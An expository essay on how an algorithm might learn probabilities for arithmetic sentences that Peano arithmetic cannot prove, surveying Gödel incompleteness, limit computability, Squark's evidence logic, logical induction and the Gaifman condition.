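# Learning probabilities for unprovable sentences from sound and computable evidence

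## Unprovable sentences and what a probability for one could mean

Mathematicians hold opinions about sentences that nobody has proved. Most number theorists expect Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, to be true, and a counterexample would astonish them. Such opinions come in degrees, so they can naturally be written as probabilities. A proof or refutation may eventually settle many of these sentences. But logicians have known since 1931 that any fixed list of axioms for arithmetic leaves some sentences neither proved nor refuted, and people have opinions about some of those too, occasionally very strong ones. The question is whether an algorithm could learn sensible probabilities for such sentences from evidence that another algorithm produces and that never, or only rarely, misleads. Discussing it takes some vocabulary from logic, the theory of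 computation and the theory of rational belief.

### Proof and truth

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A machine can check whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences in which each one is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a machine can check proofs as well. The standard example of a formal system is Peano arithmetic (PA). It has a few axioms about zero, "plus one", addition and multiplication, and an induction axiom for each property that the language of arithmetic can express. The induction axiom for a property is that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many induction axioms, but a machine can still check whether a given sentence is one of them.

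A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds of the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which logicians call the standard model. This definition does not involve axioms or machines.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that a sentence can be true without being provable. Any consistent formal system (one that never proves both a sentence and its negation) containing a modest amount of arithmetic leaves some sentence of its own language undecided. Logicians call that sentence independent of the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* starts the proof by coding sentences and proofs as numbers, so that "x codes a proof of the sentence coded by y" becomes a relation between numbers that PA can check case by case. Gödel then constructs a sentence G for which PA proves that G holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G. Suppose PA proved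 G. Then some number would code that proof, PA could verify this, and PA would also prove the negation of G. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true, because over the ordinary numbers G means that PA has no proof of G.

The second theorem gives a more natural example. Let Con(PA) be the sentence that no number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove Con(PA).

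Unprovability is relative to a system. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, proves Con(PA). But ZFC has unprovable truths of its own, and adding one as an axiom produces a new system that still has unprovable truths.

### Counting quantifiers

How hard a sentence is to settle depends largely on how many times it ranges over all the numbers. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) sets out the standard classification, whose lowest levels matter most here.

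- A Σ1 sentence has the form "there is a number n that passes this check", where the check is mechanical and always finishes. "This program halts" is one, because it amounts to "there is a number of steps after which the program has stopped".
- A Π1 sentence has the form "every number passes this check". Goldbach's conjecture is one: for any particular even number, a machine can try all the pairs of smaller primes. Con(PA) is another.
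- A Π2 sentence has the form "for every n there is an m such that the pair passes this check". The twin prime conjecture is one: for every n there is a prime p above n such that p + 2 is also prime.

PA proves every true Σ1 sentence. If some number passes the check, the calculation showing this can be written out line by line as a proof in PA. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 sentence, because a calculation can verify a counterexample. A true Π1 sentence may have no proof in PA. Each of its cases has a proof, but a proof has to be finite and there are infinitely many cases. Induction or a clever argument sometimes covers them all at once, but for some sentences, such as Con(PA), no argument available in PA does.

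A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA would therefore also show that the conjecture is true, because PA would refute it if it were false. Independence would leave the truth of the twin prime conjecture open. If that conjecture were false, there would be a largest pair of twin primes, but PA might well fail to prove the true Π1 sentence that there are no twin primes above that pair.

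The halting problem illustrates a parallel set of distinctions in the theory of computation. A set is computable if an algorithm can decide whether any given item belongs to it. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the set of halting programs is not computable. It is computably enumerable, which means that an algorithm can list its members. The algorithm runs every program in parallel, a few more steps each round, and lists the ones that stop. The theorems of PA also form a computably enumerable set, since a machine can work through all possible proofs. The set of halting programs is also limit computable, which means that an algorithm can make successive guesses about each program that eventually settle on the right answer. It first guesses "never halts" and changes the guess if the program stops. The algorithm changes its guess at most once per program, but there is no general way to tell whether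 a guess of "never halts" is final.

The same method works for Π1 sentences if the algorithm guesses that each one is true until it finds a counterexample. It fails for Π2 sentences, such as the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes. The algorithm might change its guess to "true" when it finds a new pair and back to "false" after a long search without one. No algorithm's guesses settle on the correct answer for every Π2 sentence.

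### Two kinds of uncertainty

Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, observes that most people would give each possible value of the 10^100th digit of pi a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is not random and nobody has proved that the digits of pi are evenly spread. Similarly, someone who has not yet tried dividing a huge number N by anything could reasonably give a probability of about 1/ln N that it is prime. In both cases a known procedure would find the answer, and PA (or any similar theory) proves whatever answer it finds, so we lack only the computing time.

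Uncertainty about the twin prime conjecture is different, because nobody has a procedure that would settle it given enough time. A search for a proof or a refutation might run forever. Some writers use "logical uncertainty" only for cases like the digit of pi and call this other kind "mathematical uncertainty", because it is about what is true and not just what follows from the axioms. Σ1 and Π1 sentences don't fit neatly into either category. If a program halts, running it will settle the question of whether it halts, but if it doesn't, perhaps nothing will.

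Ordinary probability theory cannot represent even the easier kind. Its axioms assume logical omniscience, meaning that anyone who satisfies them already knows every consequence of what they believe. Coherent probabilities, which give every theorem probability 1 and add up over incompatible sentences, must give the true digit of pi probability 1 from the start and the other nine digits probability 0. *Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, uses a bet on whether the googolth digit is odd to show that keeping the sensible-looking numbers anyway leads to nonsense. Suppose "odd" and "even" each get probability 0.5, and let Q be whichever of the two claims is false. Arithmetic refutes Q, and a refuted sentence implies everything, so "if Q, then this bet wins a billion dollars" is a theorem. If theorems have probability 1, winning the billion must be at least as probable as Q, which makes the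 bet worth at least half a billion dollars.

The same assumption spoils learning. The philosopher David Corfield, commenting on Yuan's post, imagines someone who has worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its top cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend points out that when the height is zero the formula gives the right area for a flat ring. A correct formula would certainly pass that test, and Corfield supposes a probability of 0.1 that the formula is wrong and passes anyway. Bayes' rule then gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. This is a perfectly good piece of reasoning, and a coherent reasoner could never do it, because for him the formula's success on the flat ring was a theorem with probability 1 before the friend opened his mouth. (So was the correctness of the formula, or its incorrectness.)

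Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, trace the difficulty to a mismatch between probability and logic. Probabilistic reasoning assigns weight to possible worlds and uses observations to rule some of them out. But logical consequences keep unfolding from the axioms, and no real reasoner ever sees them all. A reasoner who doesn't know what a hypothesis implies can't tell which observations count against it, and so can't tell which worlds to rule out.

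### When the bet never pays

At least for the digit of pi, it is clear what a good probability would be. Someone who bets on thousands of distant digits at odds of one in ten will neither gain nor lose much as the digits are computed. The usual defence of probability as a measure of belief, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, also relies on betting. On this view, probabilities are bad if a bookmaker can use them to guarantee the bettor a loss. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, builds a model of rational uncertainty about unproven statements from the idea of a fair bet.

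Suppose one ticket pays a dollar if Con(PA) is true, and another pays if it is false. The second ticket would pay on the day somebody derived 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. If PA is consistent, that day never comes, and there is no day on which the first ticket falls due either. The parties could agree to accept a proof in ZFC, but then they would be betting on what ZFC proves, and ZFC leaves other sentences undecided. For a Π2 sentence that every accepted theory leaves undecided, neither ticket can ever pay, so it is unclear what would make one price better than another.

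The simplest answer is that the sentence is true or false of the standard numbers whether or not anyone can find out, and that its probability is a degree of belief in its truth. Most mathematicians surely think about Con(PA) this way. Haim Gaifman, a logician who did much of the early work on probabilities for arithmetic, holds that independence results leave our conception of the standard numbers untouched. *Formalism 25* (2025) disputes the realism behind this view. It argues that Gaifman's account takes the unprovability of Con(PA) to reinforce realism, but Sergei Artemov's recent proof of a reformulated consistency statement inside PA would seem to reinforce it equally well, which makes realism look unfalsifiable. The same paper concedes that every known undecidable sentence of first-order arithmetic has a preferred truth value, unlike the continuum hypothesis in set theory. The formalist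 doubt seems weak for Π1 sentences such as Con(PA). The claim that PA is consistent is about all finite strings of symbols, and someone who finds that totality too vague for a definite truth value ought to find "formal proof" too vague as well. The doubt is more plausible for sentences higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

This reading also has a technical drawback. It implies that a perfectly informed believer should give every arithmetical truth probability 1, but Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities. If one could, then "has probability 1" would define truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that arithmetic cannot define its own truth. So no algorithm can compute these probabilities, even as the limit of its guesses. They could be restricted to sentences below some fixed level of the hierarchy, where truth is definable, but Mercier and colleagues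 point out that computable probabilities of this kind would cover only sentences whose quantifiers are all bounded, which excludes every interesting case.

A second answer does not use the standard numbers. A completion of PA is a consistent extension that decides every sentence of the language, and PA has many because it is incomplete. If a total weight of 1 is spread over the completions, the probability of a sentence is the weight of those that contain it. Any coherent assignment has this form. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Critch and colleagues rely on this fact, which they credit to Gaifman. They show that the prices their algorithm sets on sentences converge to such a weighting. Updating works as usual. In Yuan's example, someone who believes the axioms of PA and then comes to believe Con(PA) drops the models in which PA is inconsistent and rescales the weights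 of the rest.

Since PA does not prove Con(PA), some completions of PA contain the negation of Con(PA). In their models, some object larger than all of 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of 0 = 1". It is unclear why the possibility of such an object should lower anyone's confidence that PA is consistent. The reading explains what a probability for Con(PA) is, but it doesn't determine which one to have, since coherence allows giving these completions 99% of the weight or 1%.

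One could also treat the probability as a forecast of what people will prove. Bets on it could then be settled, and its record of success could be checked. But applied directly, this approach fails for unprovable sentences. If PA is sound, the chance of a PA proof of Con(PA) is 0, and so is the chance of a refutation. These two numbers don't add up to 1, and neither is close to people's near-certainty that PA is consistent. Forecasting proofs in stronger theories repairs this example, but requires saying which theories deserve belief. A looser version works better. It judges the probability of an unprovable sentence by how well it guides expectations about sentences that do get proofs, such as the individual cases of Goldbach's conjecture.

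### Do unprovable sentences matter?

Perhaps one should give up on probabilities for the harder kind of sentence. Physics appears to be computable. If so, whenever someone is unsure what will happen in the world because he lacks mathematical knowledge rather than data, some computation would remove the doubt, however long it took. For example, an eavesdropper wondering what an encrypted message contains has an exponentially slow method of finding out. The usual axioms may leave open whether the cipher is secure "in general", but the eavesdropper only needs to know whether some program of feasible size breaks keys of the length in actual use, which is a finite question. A theory covering only sentences that some known procedure can settle might also avoid the worst computational limits. In particular, it might come with a computable bound on how long a learner takes to become accurate, which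 is impossible for arithmetic as a whole.

The obvious reply is that general facts speed up particular calculations. Suppose a program counts the arrangements of 100 objects one at a time, and someone wants the first digit of the result. If he knows that n objects always have n! arrangements, he can quickly compute 100! instead. A reasoner who refuses to use general statements will do worse than one who uses them. The defender of the narrow view can answer that the case n = 100 is itself a sentence that a known procedure would settle, so his theory covers it. That seems right as far as it goes. The example is also weak because the general fact about n! has an easy proof, so nobody needs a probability for it.

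In a better example, the general sentence is still unproved. Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers is fast, and its verdicts are correct if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Someone who relies on the test for a number several hundred digits long is using confidence in an unproved universal sentence to set odds on a particular one, and a bet on the particular sentence can be settled. A defender of the narrow view could reply that the test can earn trust from its record on numbers that other methods have checked, without anyone assigning a probability to the hypothesis. But that record is evidence about the next number only if the cases are related, and believing that they are is very close to believing the universal sentence.

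## What sound and computable evidence would have to guarantee

The track record of Miller's primality test is sound and computable evidence. Each entry truthfully reports that the test and a slower method agreed about a particular number, and a machine can produce as many entries as we want. Ideally, all evidence for unproved sentences would be like this, but "sound" and "computable" are both imprecise. Someone who asks for sound evidence may want reports that are always true, reports that are rarely false, or a guarantee that whoever follows the evidence ends up believing the truth.

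### True reports and true beliefs

Suppose a program goes through the even numbers, prints a line for each one that is a sum of two primes, and skips the rest. Every line it prints is true, but a learner who becomes more confident of Goldbach's conjecture with each line may approach certainty even if the conjecture is false.

Printing the failures too would fix this program, but true statements can mislead in other ways. The axiom of choice, one of the usual axioms of set theory, implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). *All Mathematicians are Trollable* notes that learning this may make people doubt the axiom, although they have only learned a theorem. Trolling means exploiting such reactions by choosing which theorems to announce, and when, to push a learner's probabilities up and down.

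A learner can get to the truth even when many of the reports it receives are false, provided the procedure tosses fresh coins for each report. For a fixed mathematical sentence, only the procedure's coin tosses are random, so "false with probability at most 1/3" must refer to those tosses. With fresh coins each time, the majority of n reports is wrong with probability at most e^(−n/18), which is about 1 in 22,000 for 180 reports. If the procedure instead tosses its coins once and repeats the same answer, each report has the same error rate as before, but the repeats add no information.

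Statisticians call a learner consistent if its beliefs converge to the truth. Joseph Doob proved that a Bayesian's probability for a hypothesis converges to 1 if the hypothesis is true and to 0 if it is false, except on a set of data sequences to which the Bayesian initially gave probability 0 (discussed in Gong et al. 2021). The theorem therefore guarantees nothing to a learner who initially gave the actual facts probability 0.

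Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Schnorr Randomness and Effective Bayesian Consistency and Inconsistency*, study which truths a learner with a computable prior will reach. In their simplest case, the learner watches tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and its beliefs converge if the true bias is algorithmically random relative to the prior. Roughly, this means that the bias avoids every set of tiny probability that an algorithm can describe. But when the unknown is a whole distribution over the natural numbers, they prove that for some computable priors and computable true distributions the beliefs do not converge, although the same priors succeed on all the random distributions. Such failures occur arbitrarily close to any prior and any distribution.

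The analogy with arithmetic is discouraging, though imperfect because these learners see random draws. The answers to "does case n pass the check?" form a computable sequence, and a computable sequence is not random in this sense unless the prior gives that sequence a positive probability. So we can conclude little about the truths of arithmetic from a theorem about random truths.

### What has to be computable

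"Computable" is ambiguous in a similar way. It could mean that an algorithm can produce the reports, the weight each report deserves, or the resulting beliefs. The reports can be computable even when the weights are not. For example, Ray Solomonoff's prior weights explanations of data by the lengths of the programs that generate the data. No algorithm can compute this prior, even though the data can be something a computer can produce, such as the digits of pi. Beliefs are easy to compute if they don't have to meet any other requirement, since an algorithm can give every sentence probability 1/2.

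Requiring probabilities to be computable can also rule out those that add up over finite lists of possibilities but not over infinite ones. In a fair lottery over all the natural numbers, for example, every ticket has probability 0, yet some ticket is certain to win. *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* proves that, on a wide class of spaces, no algorithm can compute such probabilities, and argues that reasoners with bounded powers should therefore have probabilities that add up over infinite lists too.

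### What no halting algorithm can do

No algorithm can halt on every Π1 sentence and give a probability of at least 2/3 if the sentence is true and at most 1/3 if it is false. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, because "This program never halts" is a Π1 sentence. We could give the algorithm this sentence for any program and read an answer above 1/2 as "never halts".

We can even write down a sentence on which a given algorithm A fails. *Limits of Computational Learning* (Kötzing, 2012) lists the standard theorem that for any computable function f of two inputs, there is a program e whose output on x is f(e, x). This lets a program use its own text as data, so there is a program q that runs A on the sentence "q never halts", halts if A's output is above 1/2, and otherwise loops forever. If A outputs 2/3 or more, q halts and the sentence is false. If A outputs 1/3 or less, q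 loops and the sentence is true. If A never outputs anything, q runs forever, and A has failed to halt. This holds whatever evidence A uses, as long as an algorithm generates it.

The argument depends on the gap between 1/3 and 2/3. Without it, computable beliefs can give every true Π1 sentence a higher probability than every false one. One such assignment gives a Π1 sentence probability 1 if it is true, and 1 − 2^(−n) if it first fails at case n. An algorithm can compute this number to any requested accuracy. For an error below 2^(−k), it checks the first k cases and answers 1 if they all pass. But these beliefs are useless, because a false sentence whose first counterexample is case one million gets a probability within 10^(−300,000) of 1, and keeps it even after everyone has seen the counterexample.

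### Guesses that never become final

One rule assigns a Π1 sentence probability 1 until a counterexample appears and 0 afterward. The argument does not apply to this rule, because the rule never has to indicate when its probability is final. Like the guesses about halting programs, the probabilities converge to the truth for every Π1 sentence, whether or not it is provable.

Two papers in the March 1965 issue of *The Journal of Symbolic Logic* developed the general theory of such procedures. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, describes the problems that these procedures handle as "solved in the limit". Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, imagines a machine that prints "yes" or "no" and may change its answer any finite number of times. Someone who always accepts the latest answer makes only finitely many mistakes, and Putnam calls this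 deciding a question by "empirical" means.

Putnam also showed that such a machine can handle exactly those families of questions for which "yes" and "no" can both be put in the form "there is an a such that every b passes this check". If the guesses always settle, then "yes" means that there is a stage after which every guess is "yes", and likewise for "no". Conversely, if both answers have this form, the machine can list the candidates for a on both sides and guess the side of the earliest one that no b has yet ruled out. Exactly one side has a candidate that passes the check for every b, so the guesses eventually settle on that side.

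The truth of Π2 sentences is not such a family, as another self-referring program shows. Suppose a procedure issues a running probability for each Π2 sentence. Let r be a program that reads the running probability of "r prints infinitely many marks" and prints a mark at each stage where that probability is below 1/2. The sentence is Π2 because it is equivalent to "for every n there is a stage by which r has printed n marks". If the probability eventually stays below 1/2, r keeps printing and the sentence is true. If it eventually stays at or above 1/2, r stops printing and the sentence is false. Otherwise the probability crosses 1/2 infinitely often, so it never settles on the right side.

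No single procedure can work for all Π2 sentences, though some procedure works for each one. For example, either a program that prints "true" forever or one that prints "false" forever is right about the twin prime conjecture.

Taking a limit twice would be enough. *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy* (Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur, 1975) shows that repeating the limit operation finitely many times reaches every function definable in arithmetic. For twin primes, one would wait until the guesses about "there is a pair above n" had settled, move on to n + 1, and take the limit of the settled answers. But one cannot observe that the guesses about n have settled, and so cannot know when to move on.

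Even for Π1 sentences, it is impossible to know how long to wait. The lecture notes for Dartmouth's *Math 29* (2022) define a modulus of convergence as a function that gives, for each question, a time after which the guess no longer changes. A computable modulus for the halting problem would solve that problem, since one could run each program for the stated time and see whether it had stopped. Putnam considered a weaker guarantee, a fixed limit on how many times the guess can change. One change is enough for any Π1 sentence, and two are enough for a sentence like "this program halts and that one doesn't".

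### Weighing proofs by their length

The rule "believe until a counterexample appears" makes no use of proofs. *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*, which Vanessa Kosoy posted on the discussion site LessWrong in 2014 under the name Squark, proposes a scheme that relies almost entirely on them. The obstacle concerns second-hand proof. A proof in PA that s has a PA proof seems a good reason to believe s. But by Löb's theorem, PA proves "if s has a PA proof, then s" only when it already proves s. Kosoy was thinking of a machine that acts on what it can prove and has to decide whether to trust another machine that uses the same axioms.

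In evidence logic, each proof or disproof of a sentence s has weight 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits. Let q be a candidate for the probability of s. Each proof of s adds a penalty of (1 − q)² times its weight, and each disproof adds q² times its weight. The probability of s is the q that minimizes the total penalty. If several values tie, it is the interval of those values.

Penalties on both sides arise only when the axioms are inconsistent. Suppose s has a 10-bit proof and a 12-bit disproof, and ignore all other proofs. The total penalty is 2^(−10)(1 − q)² + 2^(−12)q². The proof has four times the weight of the disproof, so the total is smallest when 4(1 − q) = q, or q = 0.8. In general, with direct proofs and disproofs only, the q that minimizes the penalty is the weight of the proofs divided by the total weight of proofs and disproofs. This is the same as an earlier formula that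 Squark credits to another contributor, cousin_it, and compares to a courtroom in which both sides may present arguments.

If the axioms are consistent, a theorem gets probability 1 and a refutable sentence gets 0. An unprovable sentence has no proofs or disproofs, so every q has a penalty of zero and the answer is the whole interval from 0 to 1. This accurately reflects the lack of evidence, but it doesn't help anyone who wants a probability for Con(PA). Even a billion proofs that particular even numbers are sums of two primes wouldn't change the interval for Goldbach's conjecture, because they are proofs of other sentences.

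Squark adds rules for indirect evidence. A proof that the lower end of the interval for s is at least 0.9 penalises only values of q below 0.9, so by itself it narrows the interval to [0.9, 1]. One commenter objected that strong evidence that there is strong evidence for a claim need not be strong evidence for the claim itself. Squark replied that the strengths multiply, so two steps of strength 0.9 give 0.81.

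The reports and weights in this scheme are computable, because a machine can check a proof and count its bits, but the resulting belief is not, because distinguishing the answer 1 from the answer [0, 1] requires deciding whether s has a proof. Squark points out that capping the evidence at D bits makes the answer computable, in time exponential in D. As D grows, the answer for a theorem stays at [0, 1] until D reaches the length of the shortest proof, then jumps to 1. While the answer is [0, 1], nothing indicates whether it will jump later. Oddly, the scheme behaves better if the axioms are inconsistent, because a search will then always find proofs both for and against s, and in any ordinary encoding the proofs beyond some length hardly affect the ratio.

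Squark at first thought that the probabilities would also add up properly, at least in a version for intervals, but in a March 2014 follow-up, *Logical thermodynamics*, sees no reason why they should. To fix this, Squark proposes averaging over all assignments that obey the rules of propositional logic, giving exponentially less weight to those with a high total penalty. Squark calls this a sketch, and it is not clear that the infinite-dimensional averages exist. Under the new rule, a sentence whose shortest proof or disproof is very long would probably get a value near 1/2, which is a strange value for Con(PA).

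### Properties first

A commenter on the first post asked Squark what properties the probabilities should have, and said it would be better to start from those than to jump to an answer. That seems right, especially since Squark had to give up one of the expected properties soon after. Six properties make a reasonable checklist for any scheme.

- The learner's probabilities should converge to the truth on some stated class of sentences. The class can contain all Π1 sentences but not all Π2 sentences. Success on Π1 sentences may also have a cost elsewhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a proof by Will Sawin and Abram Demski, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2014), that under some plausible coherence conditions it forces the learner to disbelieve some true Π2 sentences.
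- In the limit, the probabilities should be coherent. Requiring this at every finite stage would be too much, since no algorithm's probabilities can respect every proof.
- Nobody should be able to troll the learner. "Believe until a counterexample appears" passes easily, because it changes its mind at most once per sentence. *An Untrollable Mathematician* describes a more interesting example, a prior devised by Sam Eisenstat that nobody can troll and that converges to coherent probabilities.
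- The learner should not be certain about unprovable sentences. "Believe until a counterexample appears" fails badly here, as it gives Con(PA) probability 1 before checking anything. If the ban on certainty covers limits as well as finite stages, it contradicts convergence to 1 on true Π1 sentences, and a scheme has to choose between them.
- Checked cases should raise the probability of the general statement. The Gaifman condition is a strict version of this: the probability that every number has a property must be the limit of the probabilities that the first n numbers all have it. A proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that the condition follows automatically if one considers only structures in which every object has a name, as each of the standard numbers does.
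- There should be a computable bound on how long the learner takes to become accurate. No learner can have one for all Π1 sentences, for the same reason that the halting problem has no computable modulus. A scheme can still aim for such a bound on a narrower class of sentences, or for a limit on the number or total size of its errors.

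## Why no algorithm's probabilities can respect every proof

Coherence comes down to two axioms. Write P(s) for the probability of a sentence s in the language of PA.

- If PA proves s, then P(s) = 1.
- If PA proves that s and t are not both true, then P(s or t) = P(s) + P(t).

The familiar rules follow from these. PA proves "s or not s", and proves that s and its negation are not both true, so P(s) + P(not s) = 1. Any sentence that PA refutes therefore has probability 0. If PA proves that s implies t, then s and "not t" are incompatible, so P(s) + 1 − P(t) is at most 1, and t is at least as probable as s. Coherent probabilities thus take account of every proof in PA, including proofs far too long to write down. No algorithm can compute such probabilities, and the first obstacle is the sentences that PA can prove or refute.

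### Weights on completions

We can arrange the sentences of arithmetic, listed as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, in a tree. One branch from the root accepts s₁ and the other accepts its negation. Each branch then splits in the same way over s₂, then over s₃, without end. Each point in the tree stands for the conjunction of the choices leading to it, and we label it with the probability of that conjunction. The root has label 1. By the second axiom, the label of each point is the sum of the labels of the two points that branch from it. A point that contradicts PA has label 0. An infinite path that never contradicts PA is a completion of PA, so the labels describe how a total weight of 1 divides among the completions. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) uses such a tree to characterise all coherent probabilities in a logic richer than that of PA.

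Labels on finite points determine weights on infinite paths only if the weights also add up over infinite lists of possibilities. Here they always do, because a proof uses only finitely many premises. If infinitely many sentences, each stronger than the last, cannot all be true together, then finitely many of them already contradict each other, and every sentence from that point on has probability 0.

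This is why the fair lottery over the natural numbers poses no problem for coherent probabilities, although *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* proves that no algorithm can compute the lottery's probabilities. In that proof, a machine reads a description of a set of numbers piece by piece and has to give a first estimate of the set's probability after finitely many pieces. Suppose that by then it has read only that the set contains the numbers from 1 to m. The set could turn out to contain every number, with probability 1, or only those m numbers, with probability 0, and no estimate is within 1/3 of both.

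Coherent probabilities can resemble this lottery. They can give probability 1 to each sentence "n does not code a proof of 0 = 1" and still give Con(PA) only 0.9. But the missing 0.1 lies on the completions that contain the negation of Con(PA). Also, a sentence is a finite string, so a machine can read all of it before answering. If coherent probabilities are uncomputable, it must be for another reason.

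### Putnam's two demands

In *A Definition of Degree of Confirmation for Very Rich Languages* (1956), Putnam took up the common complaint that Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic defined degrees of confirmation only for drastically simplified languages. Mercier and colleagues find two demands in Putnam's work: the language should be rich enough to state scientific hypotheses, and the probabilities should be accessible, since Putnam thought of an inductive logic as the design of a machine that learns. They take the language of arithmetic as a minimum for the first demand and computability as the ideal for the second.

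Carnap's language had names for individuals, a few simple properties and no quantifiers. In *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (1982), Gaifman and Snir used a much richer language, which adds empirical predicates such as "toss n lands heads" to the full language of arithmetic. Their possible worlds all contain exactly the standard numbers and differ only in empirical facts, such as how the tosses land. Every true sentence of pure arithmetic therefore has probability 1, and every false one has probability 0.

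They call such an assignment computable if an algorithm can find its values on simple combinations of empirical facts, because these values determine all the others. For a fair coin, "toss 3 lands heads and toss 7 lands tails" has probability 1/4. But "toss 3 lands heads and Con(PA) is true" has probability 1/2 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. When other arithmetical sentences replace Con(PA), finding the probability is as hard as finding out whether that sentence is true.

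Mercier and colleagues object that this definition removes the reason for including arithmetic. The objection seems a little harsh, because arithmetic lets Gaifman and Snir state hypotheses such as "some algorithm generates this sequence of tosses". Their framework gives these hypotheses definite probabilities, even when no algorithm can compute those probabilities. But it doesn't help someone who is unsure about Con(PA).

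Gaifman and Snir call it dogmatic to give a consistent sentence probability 0, because no later evidence can raise that probability. They also prove that avoiding dogmatism over wider classes of sentences requires probabilities that are harder to define.

### The Gaifman condition turns probability into truth

Mercier and colleagues prove that any coherent probabilities over PA that satisfy the Gaifman condition give 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. So it changes nothing to drop the assumption that arithmetical truths have probability 1 and keep only the two axioms and the Gaifman condition.

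The proof works up the arithmetical hierarchy one quantifier at a time. It uses the "some" form of the condition: the probability that some number has a property is the limit, as n grows, of the probability that at least one of the first n numbers has it. The lowest level contains the sentences that a finite calculation can settle. PA proves the true ones and refutes the false ones, so the true ones have probability 1 and the false ones have probability 0.

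Suppose the probabilities of all instances of "some number has the property" are right, meaning 1 for true instances and 0 for false ones. If the sentence is true, some instance has probability 1, and the sentence must be at least as probable as that instance. If it is false, every instance has probability 0, and so does every finite "or" of instances. The sentence's probability is the limit of these, so it is also 0. A sentence about all numbers is the negation of a sentence about some number, so its probability is right too. One such step covers Con(PA), two cover the twin prime conjecture, and repeating the step covers every sentence of arithmetic.

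(The printed statement of this theorem has a slip. It multiplies the probabilities of incompatible sentences instead of adding them, which would force s and its negation both to have probability 1. The proof uses the sum.)

Arithmetic cannot define these probabilities, because "has probability 1" would then define truth, which Tarski's theorem rules out. To prove the theorem, suppose that some formula T of arithmetic held of exactly the codes of true sentences. The construction that Gödel used for his sentence G also produces a sentence L for which PA proves that L holds if and only if T does not hold of L's code. T then fails to hold of L's code if L is true and holds of it if L is false, so no such formula exists. Since arithmetic can define whatever finitely many repeated limits produce, even such limits cannot produce these probabilities.

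A coherent reasoner who satisfies the Gaifman condition must therefore be certain of every truth of arithmetic before checking a single case, and so has nothing in arithmetic left to learn.

### What a good prior was supposed to do

Hutter and colleagues began instead with a list of properties they wanted a prior to have. It should agree with what the reasoner already knows, reduce to ordinary deduction when all the probabilities are 0 or 1, and allow Bayesian updating. It should also let the reasoner become confident in a universal hypothesis after seeing enough of its cases.

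The last wish is met exactly when the probabilities satisfy both the Gaifman condition and the Cournot condition. The Cournot condition, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, requires positive probability for every sentence that is true in some "separating" model. Roughly, a model is separating if any two different functions that the language can describe differ at some object that the language can name. Both conditions matter because the probability that all cases hold, given that the first n do, is P(all hold) divided by P(the first n hold). This ratio approaches 1 exactly when the denominator falls to P(all hold) and P(all hold) is not 0.

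Priors satisfying both conditions exist. To define one, we list every sentence that has a separating model, choose one such model for each, and give the ith chosen model weight 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights, 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

This definition doesn't provide a method for computing the probabilities, because no algorithm can decide which sentences have separating models or, in general, what else is true in the model chosen for each. Hutter and colleagues admit this, call their worked example of a reasoning agent fictitious, and leave the problem of approximating it open.

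Their prior lets a reasoner be unsure whether all ravens are black and learn from the ravens he sees. But if he updates on the Peano axioms, which their logic can express as a single sentence, his probabilities are coherent over PA and still satisfy the Gaifman condition. By the theorem of Mercier and colleagues, his probabilities then match the truth on every arithmetical sentence.

Hutter and colleagues also consider a stronger Cournot condition, which gives positive probability to every sentence that has a model. This conflicts with the Gaifman condition. For example, let T be the Peano axioms in their logic. If T is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency, so T has a model in which "T is inconsistent" is true. The stronger condition therefore gives positive probability to T together with "T is inconsistent". The Gaifman condition gives it probability 0, because T proves, for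 each number, that it does not code a proof of a contradiction. A coherent reasoner therefore cannot both satisfy the Gaifman condition and keep some doubt about every unprovable sentence.

### Building a completion one sentence at a time

Mercier and colleagues next drop the Gaifman condition and keep only the two axioms. Some probabilities that satisfy the axioms alone are limit computable. The simplest come from a single completion of PA and assign probability 1 to the sentences in it and 0 to the rest.

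We can build a completion by going through the list s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, accepting each sentence unless PA and the earlier choices refute it, in which case we accept its negation. An algorithm can assume there is no refutation until it finds one, then switch to the negation and reconsider the later choices. The choice about s₁ changes at most once. After it settles, the choice about s₂ can change at most once more, and so on down the list.

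We can also bound the number of changes. At each stage, the guesses about the first n sentences are the earliest combination, in dictionary order with "accept" before "reject", that no proof found so far has ruled out. There are 2^n combinations and the guesses only move forward through them, so they change at most 2^n − 1 times. This is the weaker kind of guarantee that Putnam considered in 1965. The bound is of little practical use, since for the first hundred sentences it is about 10^30.

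The result depends heavily on the order of the list. If the first sentence is "PA is inconsistent", the procedure accepts it, because PA cannot refute it without proving Con(PA). The final probabilities are then coherent but assign probability 1 to "PA is inconsistent".

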